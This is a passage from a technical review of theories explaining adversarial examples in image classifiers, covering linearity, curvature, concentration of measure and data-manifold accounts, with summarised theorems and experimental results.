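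Another of Tanay and Griffin's experiments suggests that overfitting is not the whole cause. They normalised each pixel separately before training, which magnified the pixels that rarely change, and chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. The resulting SVM had a test error of 1.2%, slightly lower than with raw pixels, yet it was strongly tilted, by about 85°. For deep networks, they only hypothesised that a nonlinear version of the same tilt causes adversarial examples, and they conceded that they did not know how to regularise these networks against it.

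Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, described how ordinary training could tilt a linear boundary without any noise to fit. Suppose that the data have the same constant value Δ_k along each of several directions. These directions say nothing about the class, but a weight on one of them adds a constant to every score, just as the classifier's bias term does. Gradient descent on the usual loss favours solutions in which the weights and the bias are small together, so it spreads the constant over all these directions and tilts the boundary. Nar and colleagues proved that the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, is then at most

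1 / √(1/M² + B² Σ_k Δ_k²)

where M is the widest possible margin and B is the bias after a fixed rescaling. If M = 1 and the second term under the root is 24, the margin is at most 0.2. The theorem covers linear classifiers, but they also found that the last hidden layer of a small CIFAR-10 network had outputs confined to few dimensions, which is the condition that the theorem needs.

Nar and colleagues also questioned the comparison with radial basis function classifiers, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used as evidence for linearity. These classifiers are more resistant to adversarial examples, but they can differ from neural networks in training as well as in nonlinearity, so the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

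### Random networks

A network with random weights is the clearest case in which the score does not grow with the dimension. If a linear score has a random weight vector of length 1 and an input of length √d, where d is the number of input values, the score is typically about 1 in size, because most of its terms cancel. Its slope is also 1, so moving the input a distance of about 1 along the weight vector changes the score's sign. That distance is 1/√d of the input's length, or about 0.26% for an input the size of an ImageNet picture.

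Several theorems extend this calculation to networks with hidden layers and random Gaussian weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) does so for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs) in which each layer is far narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) removes that restriction for networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers networks of any fixed depth. The results hold with high probability for any fixed nonzero input, except that the result for one hidden layer requires an input of length √d.

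| Theorem | Conditions on the network | Attack | Perturbation, as a share of the input's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU layers that shrink sharply | Many small gradient steps | About 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, narrower than exponential in d; for ReLUs, also somewhat wider than d | One gradient step | A constant times 1/√d |
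| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number of ReLU layers, none extremely narrow compared with the widest | One gradient step | A constant times 1/√d; the constant grows exponentially with depth |

Bubeck and colleagues proved their result by showing that the gradient barely changes over the distance an attacker needs. For an input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both roughly constant, so a step of constant length is enough to change the output's sign. The gradient barely changes until the perturbation's length approaches √d, so the function is almost linear over that step. Bubeck and colleagues regard this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. In experiments on random networks with one hidden layer, a single gradient step changed the sign for every sample once the input dimension and the width both exceeded 50.

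In an earlier proof, Daniely and Schacham showed that the gradient stays above a minimum length everywhere near the input. An attacker who keeps following it must therefore eventually change the output's sign, even if the gradient's direction changes along the way. The proof doesn't require the function to be linear.

These theorems describe networks before training. A random network computes an arbitrary function whose sign is easy to change, but changing it does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Training aligns the weights with patterns in the data, which allows the score to grow as fast as the perturbation's effect. A theorem about most settings of the weights may therefore not apply to the unusual settings that training finds. Depth also matters. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network becomes almost constant when its depth grows as a suitable power of d, so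 there is no sign change to find. They left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks of depth 2 to 8, which had learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Every image was scaled to a length of 28, so the theoretical distance ‖x‖/√d was 1. Gradient descent fooled the networks on most of 1,000 images within a few units. These distances roughly agree with the theory, but they don't show whether the trained networks were nearly linear or just had large gradients.

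### Slope and curvature

To separate the two, add one more term to the linear approximation of the loss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g gives the slope, which determines how much a small step changes the loss. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels, gives the curvature, which determines how quickly a prediction based on the slope becomes inaccurate as the step grows. "Too linear" describes low curvature, but an attack also needs a steep slope, and a linear function can be almost flat.

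Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this approximation to bound the length of the shortest perturbation that fools a classifier. Let c be the rise in loss needed for a mistake and ν the largest curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of that curvature, the length is exactly

r = (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

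When ν = 0 this becomes c/‖g‖, which is the linear prediction. The table gives some values for c = 1.

| Slope ‖g‖ | Curvature ν | Length predicted from the slope alone | Actual length r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 10 | 0.4 |

Only the third classifier is robust, and it is as linear as the first. The fourth has the same small gradient as the third, but it has an adversarial example much closer to the input, which an attacker relying on the gradient alone would not expect.

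Within each region of input space, a ReLU network's logits are exactly linear, but the gradient changes abruptly from one region to the next, and a perturbation of the allowed size can cross many regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured curvature as the change in the gradient of the loss over a small but finite step. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples, and found that the curvature at 100 test images fell sharply.

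Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then attacked both versions with a budget of 4/255. The original network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. The robust version kept 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD. FGSM, which takes a single step, thus finds most of the errors that PGD finds on the robust network, but misses more than a third of them on the original. They concluded that linearity of the loss helps robustness, contrary to the "too linear" hypothesis.

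### Why a straight loss can protect a network

Part of this disagreement arises because Goodfellow and colleagues made their argument about a network's scores, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured its loss. A score can be both straight and steep because it can rise or fall without limit, but the loss can't fall below zero, which limits how steep it can be while staying straight.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured straightness by the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

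γ(ε, x) = max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ |

If a perturbation δ raises the linear estimate of the loss by g·δ, the opposite perturbation −δ lowers it by the same amount. The actual loss is within γ of the estimate at both points and can't be negative, so g·δ is at most L(x) + γ, and the loss at x + δ is at most 2L(x) + 2γ. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.05. With γ = 0.1, no perturbation within the budget can raise that loss above 0.3, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 74%.

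For a confidently classified image, then, a loss that is linear across the whole budget must also be nearly flat. A fragile linear classifier has linear scores, but its loss starts near zero and curves upwards as the attack proceeds. Both sides can therefore be right about the functions they studied. The gap between FGSM and PGD on the standard ResNet-18 still counts against a purely linear account of deep networks, because a single step is already the best attack on two-class logistic regression, however much the loss curves.

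If low curvature protects a network, training for it directly should make the network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized changes in the gradient near each training image, without training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a wide residual network trained this way kept 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% after adversarial training and zero after ordinary training. In this test, low curvature accounts for much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

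Qin and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on γ, the worst violation of linearity near each image, and usually on the slope of the loss as well. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, their ImageNet network was 47.0% accurate on the first 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Training took 7 hours instead of 36, because finding the worst violation took two gradient steps per image, while the usual attack took thirty. The method had no accuracy advantage at 16/255, where every network they tested was less than 8% accurate under attack.

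We can't tell how robust a network is from straightness alone. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 clothing images, and recorded every step of a PGD attack on 3,000 images per network. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar alignment between gradients at successive steps. The number of steps before the first mistake distinguished them better. The study used one small architecture and an easy dataset, but the result is what we should expect if networks can be equally straight and still differ in slope or in distance from the decision boundary.

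### When training bends the loss

During FGSM training, a reasonably robust network can drop to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs, even on its own training images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting" in *Fast is better than free*. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with a budget of 8/255, for networks trained on one-step attacks that began either at the original image or at a random point within the budget.

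| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy does not predict the collapse. When the first of these runs was stopped before the collapse, the network had 38.86% accuracy under PGD, so it had learned some real robustness that it lost with further training.

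Curvature explains how this can happen. FGSM training lowers the loss at a single point for each image, found from the gradient. It can do so by flattening the loss across the whole perturbation budget, or by curving it so that the gradient no longer points towards the worst perturbations. Qin and colleagues measured the difference by training the same architecture against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and robust accuracy was 0%. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. When they penalised γ alone, two steps were enough to reach 44.5%. How linear a network is near its data therefore depends heavily on training, and isn't fixed by its choice of units.

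Wong and colleagues suspected that the training attacks lacked variety. An FGSM step from the original image changes each value by either exactly ε, up or down, or nothing, so the network never trains on changes in between. In collapsed networks, the perturbations that PGD found did contain more of these intermediate values. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that random starts work because they make the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over a shorter distance. This fits the failure at large step sizes, as well as a result at a budget of 16/255, where FGSM training with random starts reached only 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD training.

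Random starts may only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed it on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) trained a network without random starts, using plain FGSM examples and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the network began to collapse. The network overfitted and recovered several times but still ended up robust.

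## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

Under the linearity and tilting accounts, adversarial examples result from faults in the classifier, so a better classifier could in principle avoid them. Other researchers have argued that the cause is the number of input dimensions. They proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, every classifier has an error or a decision boundary close to most inputs, however it is trained. Researchers dispute whether photographs satisfy these assumptions and whether the distances the theorems guarantee are short enough to matter.

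### Concentration of measure

The theorems rest on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that isn't tiny. The Gaussian distribution is the easiest case. Suppose each of an input's n values comes independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The input's squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ², so its length is nearly always close to σ√n. For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 55σ. Two independent inputs are typically 78σ apart.

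Now suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and that its errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond some flat surface. Whether an input is an error then depends only on its position along the direction perpendicular to that surface, and the inputs' positions along any single direction follow a bell curve. A bell curve has 1% of its area beyond 2.33σ, so the surface lies 2.33σ from the centre, and half of all inputs are within that distance of an error. This distance is the same in any number of dimensions. A typical input is 55σ long, but it has to move in only one direction to become an error, which is the same √n effect as in linear models.

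Arranging the errors in some other shape would not help. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a half-space has the fewest points near it of all sets with the same probability. If the errors have probability μ, the share of inputs within a distance r of an error is therefore at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With μ = 1%, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65σ, which is 8% of a typical input's length. Greater accuracy helps only slowly. If the classifier errs on one input in a million, half of all inputs are still within 4.75σ of an error, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance.

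### Two concentric spheres

Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere concentrate in much the same way. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used this to build a problem whose data they could describe exactly. The classifier had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3.

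"Adversarial Spheres" trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere, returning to the sphere after each step so that every point tried belonged to that class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

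Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. For one error in 10 million points, this limit is 0.23. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and measured average distances close to the limit for the networks' error rates. On this problem, then, the networks' few errors are enough to explain their fragility, without any particular flaw in their decision boundaries.

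The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. One of the three designs had an ellipsoidal decision boundary with 500 coefficients, and it classified every point correctly if they all lay between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached such a solution. With a million training points, most coefficients ended up outside that range, yet it made no errors on 20 million test points, because the effects of the wrong coefficients average out on a typical point. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that is robust on the spheres. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on them, because a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to others on its own.

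### Theorems about every classifier

Three theorems extend the argument beyond spheres. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) covers every distribution that concentrates strongly enough. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats images as points in a cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise.

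| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Assumption about the classifier | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrates as strongly as a sphere or a Gaussian | Errs on a fixed share of inputs, such as 1% | Nearly all inputs lie within about 1/√n of an error, relative to typical distances |
| Shafahi and colleagues | The density of the class never exceeds U | Assigns the class at most half of the cube | An image from the class is misclassified or within ε (ℓ2) of another label, with probability at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε) |
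| Fawzi and colleagues | Changing the generator's input by t changes the image by at most L·t | Assigns no class more than half of the images | The share of images within η of another label is at least 1 − 1.25·exp(−η²/2L²) |

Mahloujifar and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, and that more than 99% of inputs lie within a distance b of any set containing at least half of them. Then more than half of the inputs must lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the "safe" inputs, those farther than b from every error, would make up at least half of the total. More than 99% of inputs would then lie within b of a safe input, and some of those would be errors, which contradicts the definition of safe. Applying the concentration assumption again, to the inputs within b of an error, shows that more than 99% of inputs lie within 2b of an error.

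The other two theorems don't assume that the classifier makes any errors. A classifier has to label every point in the cube, so if it assigns at most half of the cube to one class, other labels cover at least half, and almost every point is close to that region. If that class's images are spread evenly over the cube (U = 1), more than 99% of them are misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a point with another label. By comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are about 23 apart. The guarantee is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm, which most benchmarks use. On the cube, it means little for ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than 1 unless the classifier assigns the class a very small share of the volume.

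In Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of a point that the classifier labels differently. If the generator has d random inputs and its images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, this distance is small relative to the images' length when L is much less than √d. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that if two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, the share guaranteed to have a perturbation that changes both classifiers' labels is 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for a single classifier. Accurate classifiers rarely disagree, so adversarial examples would transfer between them even if none were linear.

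### Errors under random noise

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but the noisy copies of a photograph do if the noise is Gaussian. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this to apply the inequality to real networks. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that a network misclassifies when the noise has standard deviation σ. If the errors fill a half-space, the nearest one lies at a distance of

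−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from the clean image. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, some 24 times as much.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the half-space prediction. Adversarially trained networks deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. Individual images can deviate too. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies, so the predicted distance to a "poodle" error was 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but when any wrong class counted, it found an "indri" at 0.024.

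The half-space prediction for clean images is an empirical observation about these networks, but the corresponding limit for the noisy copies is proven for any network: at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this limit, so making the noisy copies much more robust would require reducing the networks' error rate in noise.

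This link also provides an easy test of defences. Several published ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, did not improve performance in Gaussian noise, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 did. The exception was Mądry's robust MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations but performed no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

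The theorem doesn't explain why networks make errors on noisy images, and those errors are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images with added noise (σ = 0.15) reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. Random noise and adversarial attacks may expose the same weakness, but showing that they do wouldn't explain what it is.

### Changing only a few pixels

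Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, gave a geometric argument that assumes nothing about the data. They argued that an attacker can make a ReLU network with m classes give any chosen label by changing only about m input values, if there is no limit on the size of each change.

Suppose a network outputs m class scores and the attacker changes only m of its inputs. Within each region where the network is linear, the attacker can find the input changes that produce a given change in the scores by solving m linear equations in m unknowns, which nearly always have a solution. The attacker picks an image of the desired class, draws a path from the current scores to that image's scores, and follows it in small steps, solving the equations again in each new linear region. The steps may add up to a large change, but they always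 alter the same m inputs. The path can get stuck at the edge of a region, but changing one extra input usually lets the attacker continue.

Shamir and colleagues tried this on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. By changing the same 11 of 784 pixels in different ways, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. They found no solution with 10 pixels. The argument allows pixel values outside the valid range, so it doesn't prove that such examples exist among real images. It also fails for the ℓ2 norm, in which many small steps can add up to a long perturbation.

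They also objected to explanations based on concentration. Natural images of a class may be a tiny fraction of the region of inputs that the network assigns to that class. If these images all lay deep inside the region, none of them would be vulnerable, even though most points in the region could still be near its edge, as the theorems require.

### Are the guaranteed distances short enough?

Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit their theorem places on robustness with the measured robustness of trained classifiers. They trained an image generator, which takes 100 random numbers as input, on CIFAR-10 and estimated how smooth it was. According to the theorem, a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length is enough to alter any classifier's label on at least a quarter of the generated images. The measured distance to a label change was 0.02% for an ordinary wide residual network and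 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the theorem would allow a classifier 500 times as robust as the first and 50 times as robust as the second. The smoothness estimate was conservative, so the true limit may be lower.

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether their sphere theorem has a counterpart for MNIST. They built an artificial error set by cutting off the 1% of digits furthest along the direction in which digits vary most, then compared it with the errors of real networks.

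| Error set on MNIST | Share of images in it | Average ℓ2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial half-space | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Mądry's robust network | 1.4% | about 5.0, probably an overestimate |

No theorem that considers only the data and a 1% error rate can guarantee an average distance below 6.59, so geometry doesn't explain why the ordinary network's errors are so much closer. The sphere is the same in every direction, but digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a classifier's errors can lie far away along the directions with the most variation.

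Later researchers estimated such limits for CIFAR-10. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method and found, in most settings, a large gap between the best robust networks and the limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) raised the estimated limit further. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, concentration still allows a robust accuracy above 93.7%, about 20 percentage points more than the best entry in RobustBench. The estimate shows only that there is a set of misclassified images that would allow this accuracy, and a network may not be able to learn it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) added the condition that errors fall on images with uncertain labels, as real classifiers' errors tend to. This lowered the estimated limit in every setting, so part of the gap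 may come from counting error sets that no realistic classifier would have.

### What human robustness implies

The cube and generator theorems apply to any rule for labelling images, including a person's judgement. If photographs met the assumptions and the guaranteed distances were tiny, small perturbations would change people's answers too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore concluded that if people really are robust to small perturbations, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. A generator with 100 inputs is compatible with human robustness, because the distances the theorem guarantees for it are still large.

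The premise that people are robust to adversarial examples is plausible but hard to test. Nobody can compute the input gradient of a person's visual system, so people have never faced an attack as strong as those used on networks. Human robustness also doesn't bear directly on theorems that assume a classifier makes some errors. Image benchmarks define the correct label by what people see, so people make no errors by that definition and the theorems don't apply to them.

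### Varying the number of pixels

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that high dimension itself causes adversarial examples. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, and proved that this multiplies both the limit on robustness and the length of the image by b. Ordinarily trained networks became easier to fool on larger digits, but this was a weakness of their training, since adversarially trained networks tolerated perturbations about twice as long each time the image width doubled. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, even though both use images with about 3,100 values. They attributed this to the greater complexity of the photographs, which spread over more of the cube.

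In *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank high-resolution images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. Their three datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, photographs of food in 30 classes, and synthetic images classified by which of ten image generators made them. For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with denoising of the input, for a total of 192 networks.

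They first checked whether real classes satisfy the cube theorem's assumption of a bounded density. They enclosed the images of each class in the smallest box aligned with the class's main directions of variation, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn). For the density to stay bounded as n grows, λ must shrink towards zero. Instead, the average λ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, and λ also rose for the other datasets. To fill so many dimensions, they had to make up to 100 altered copies of each picture, so the boxes may be smaller than the true classes.

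A class confined to such a box has a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere, so the theorem's guarantee becomes useful only when the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π. With λ = 0.80, that threshold is about 0.25, a typical change of 0.5 to every value, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Real attacks needed mean squared changes of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or less. (Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also corrected a misprint in the theorem's exponent, and the table of theorems above uses their version.)

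*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise it, that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in an exponentially small volume. The measured classes appear to meet this condition. The classes must also be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check that for photographs.

The theorem's assumption did not hold, but its prediction about dimension was partly correct. For the most robust network at each size, the table shows the perturbation needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The lengths were calculated from the mean squared changes.

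| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 66.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 31.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Synthetic images | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of between 6 and 23, while the number of values rose 39-fold. It would have fallen 39-fold if the length of the perturbation had stayed constant, as it would for Gaussian data, and not at all if the larger pictures had behaved like enlarged digits at their limit of robustness. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label needed about two to four times the mean squared change on average, and they also became easier as the pictures grew.

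Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this trend. A simple construction suggests that geometry doesn't force it. A classifier for 256 × 256 pictures could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the result to a robust 64 × 64 network. Averaging can't increase the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a change per value as fooling the small network. On the seeds, however, the most robust network trained directly on 256 × 256 pictures tolerated only about a ninth as large a change as the best 64 × 64 network. Much of the extra fragility at high resolution therefore seems to come from how networks use the additional detail. Shrinking the pictures would probably reduce accuracy, though, since the low-resolution networks were typically less accurate on clean images.

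## Do adversarial examples arise in directions where natural images do not vary?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixel values would allow. In CIFAR-10, for example, 216 out of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. Researchers often assume that photographs lie near a data manifold, a curved, low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible inputs. A network trained only on images near this surface gets almost no information about how to classify inputs just off it, and several researchers think most adversarial examples lie there.

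### A line of data in a plane

Suppose that each input has two values and that all the training data lie on the horizontal axis, with class A at (10, 0) and class B at (−10, 0). A linear classifier computes the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and predicts A if s is positive. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient

∂L/∂w_i = (∂L/∂s) · x_i

Since x₂ is zero in every training input, the gradient for w₂ is always zero, so w₂ keeps its random starting value throughout training.

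If w₂ started at 1 and training has raised w₁ from 0 to 0.3, the scores are 3 and −3, so the classifier labels both inputs correctly with 95% confidence. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to move (10, 0) 10 units along the line of data, but only 3 units straight down. With 100 unused input values instead of one, each with a starting weight of 1, the attacker can change them all at once, and a total distance of 0.3 is enough. The boundary is tilted, as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt comes from the starting weights, not from overfitting.

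Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the d input directions unused, and that only the first layer is trained. If k of the m hidden units are active for an input, the part of the gradient that points across the data has, with high probability, a length of at least

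√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active and 90% of the directions unused, this is about 0.47, regardless of the number of dimensions. As with random networks, a step much shorter than a typical input can therefore change the output considerably. Melamed and colleagues also proved that a short perturbation in the unused directions changes the predicted label, provided these directions greatly outnumber the hidden units. The same direction works for every input, with its sign reversed for the other class.

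If untrained weights cause the problem, making them smaller should help. In an experiment on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer made a three-layer network harder to fool, but hardly affected attacks that stayed within those 32 dimensions. An L2 penalty also shrinks the unused weights at every training step, yet many networks trained with weight decay, which has much the same effect, are still easy to fool. The theorem doesn't cover real photographs, which vary at least slightly in most directions and so leave few weights completely untrained.

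### Codimension

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the codimension, the number of input dimensions d minus the dimension k of the data manifold. To be robust within a distance ε, a classifier has to be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. This tube has d dimensions even when k is small.

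Adversarial training controls the classifier only within balls of radius ε around the N training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, when ε is small enough for the tube not to overlap itself, these balls fill at most the following share of it:

[π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · ε^k · N / V

Here V is the manifold's k-dimensional volume and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a surface (k = 2) of area V, the limit simplifies to 2πε²N/(dV). In one of the paper's test problems, the classes were two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points covered both squares completely, but by this formula the balls fill at most 29% of the tube in 12 dimensions and 0.7% in 502.

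On this problem, adversarially trained networks became easier to fool as the codimension grew. Even with 6,498 training points, they were less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450, which made no errors. When a point moves straight off one square, its nearest training point is still on that square until it is about halfway to the other. The volume argument shows only that training on balls can't guarantee robustness in the rest of the tube. A network extends the patterns it has learned into that region, so its behaviour there isn't arbitrary.

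Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also found that 88% to 97% of FGSM perturbations for two concentric circles were within 10° of perpendicular to the data. This is weaker evidence than it looks. In two dimensions, the perpendicular direction leads straight to the other circle, so a good classifier's gradient would also point that way. With 500 extra dimensions, almost any random vector is within 10° of perpendicular.

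Codimension can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, either. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have a codimension of 1, yet an attack that stayed on the data manifold found errors close to typical points.

### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed an explanation of how the decision boundary gets so close to the data. They picture the images as a flat sheet in a three-dimensional box, with the two classes arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. In their model, training first pulls the boundary towards the sheet until it lies almost flat against it (the "clinging" phase), then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes below one class and above the other. The boundary does not form the vertical walls between the squares that we might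 expect.

Shallow dimples are easier to learn than walls, and they can separate the classes if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. An attacker therefore needs only a short vertical step to cross the boundary. That step looks like noise because it is spread over many pixels and doesn't lead towards real images of the other class. On this view, adversarial training deepens the dimples, which makes them harder to learn and makes the network more likely to misclassify small clusters of images.

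Shamir and colleagues saw both phases when they trained a small network on a line in a plane and on a plane in a cube. They couldn't view the boundary of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 directly, so they measured its average distance from the test images. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits their model, but the boundary was already close to the images before training, as we would expect from theorems about random networks.

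They also tested whether adversarial perturbations point off the manifold. They approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They compared each perturbation's full length with the length of its part along the manifold, and measured how much that part contributed to the change in the network's scores. The last column, calculated from the dimensions, shows the contribution expected if the network's gradient pointed in a random direction.

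| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Full length ÷ part along manifold | Same ratio for random vectors | Contribution of that part | Contribution if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% | 2% |

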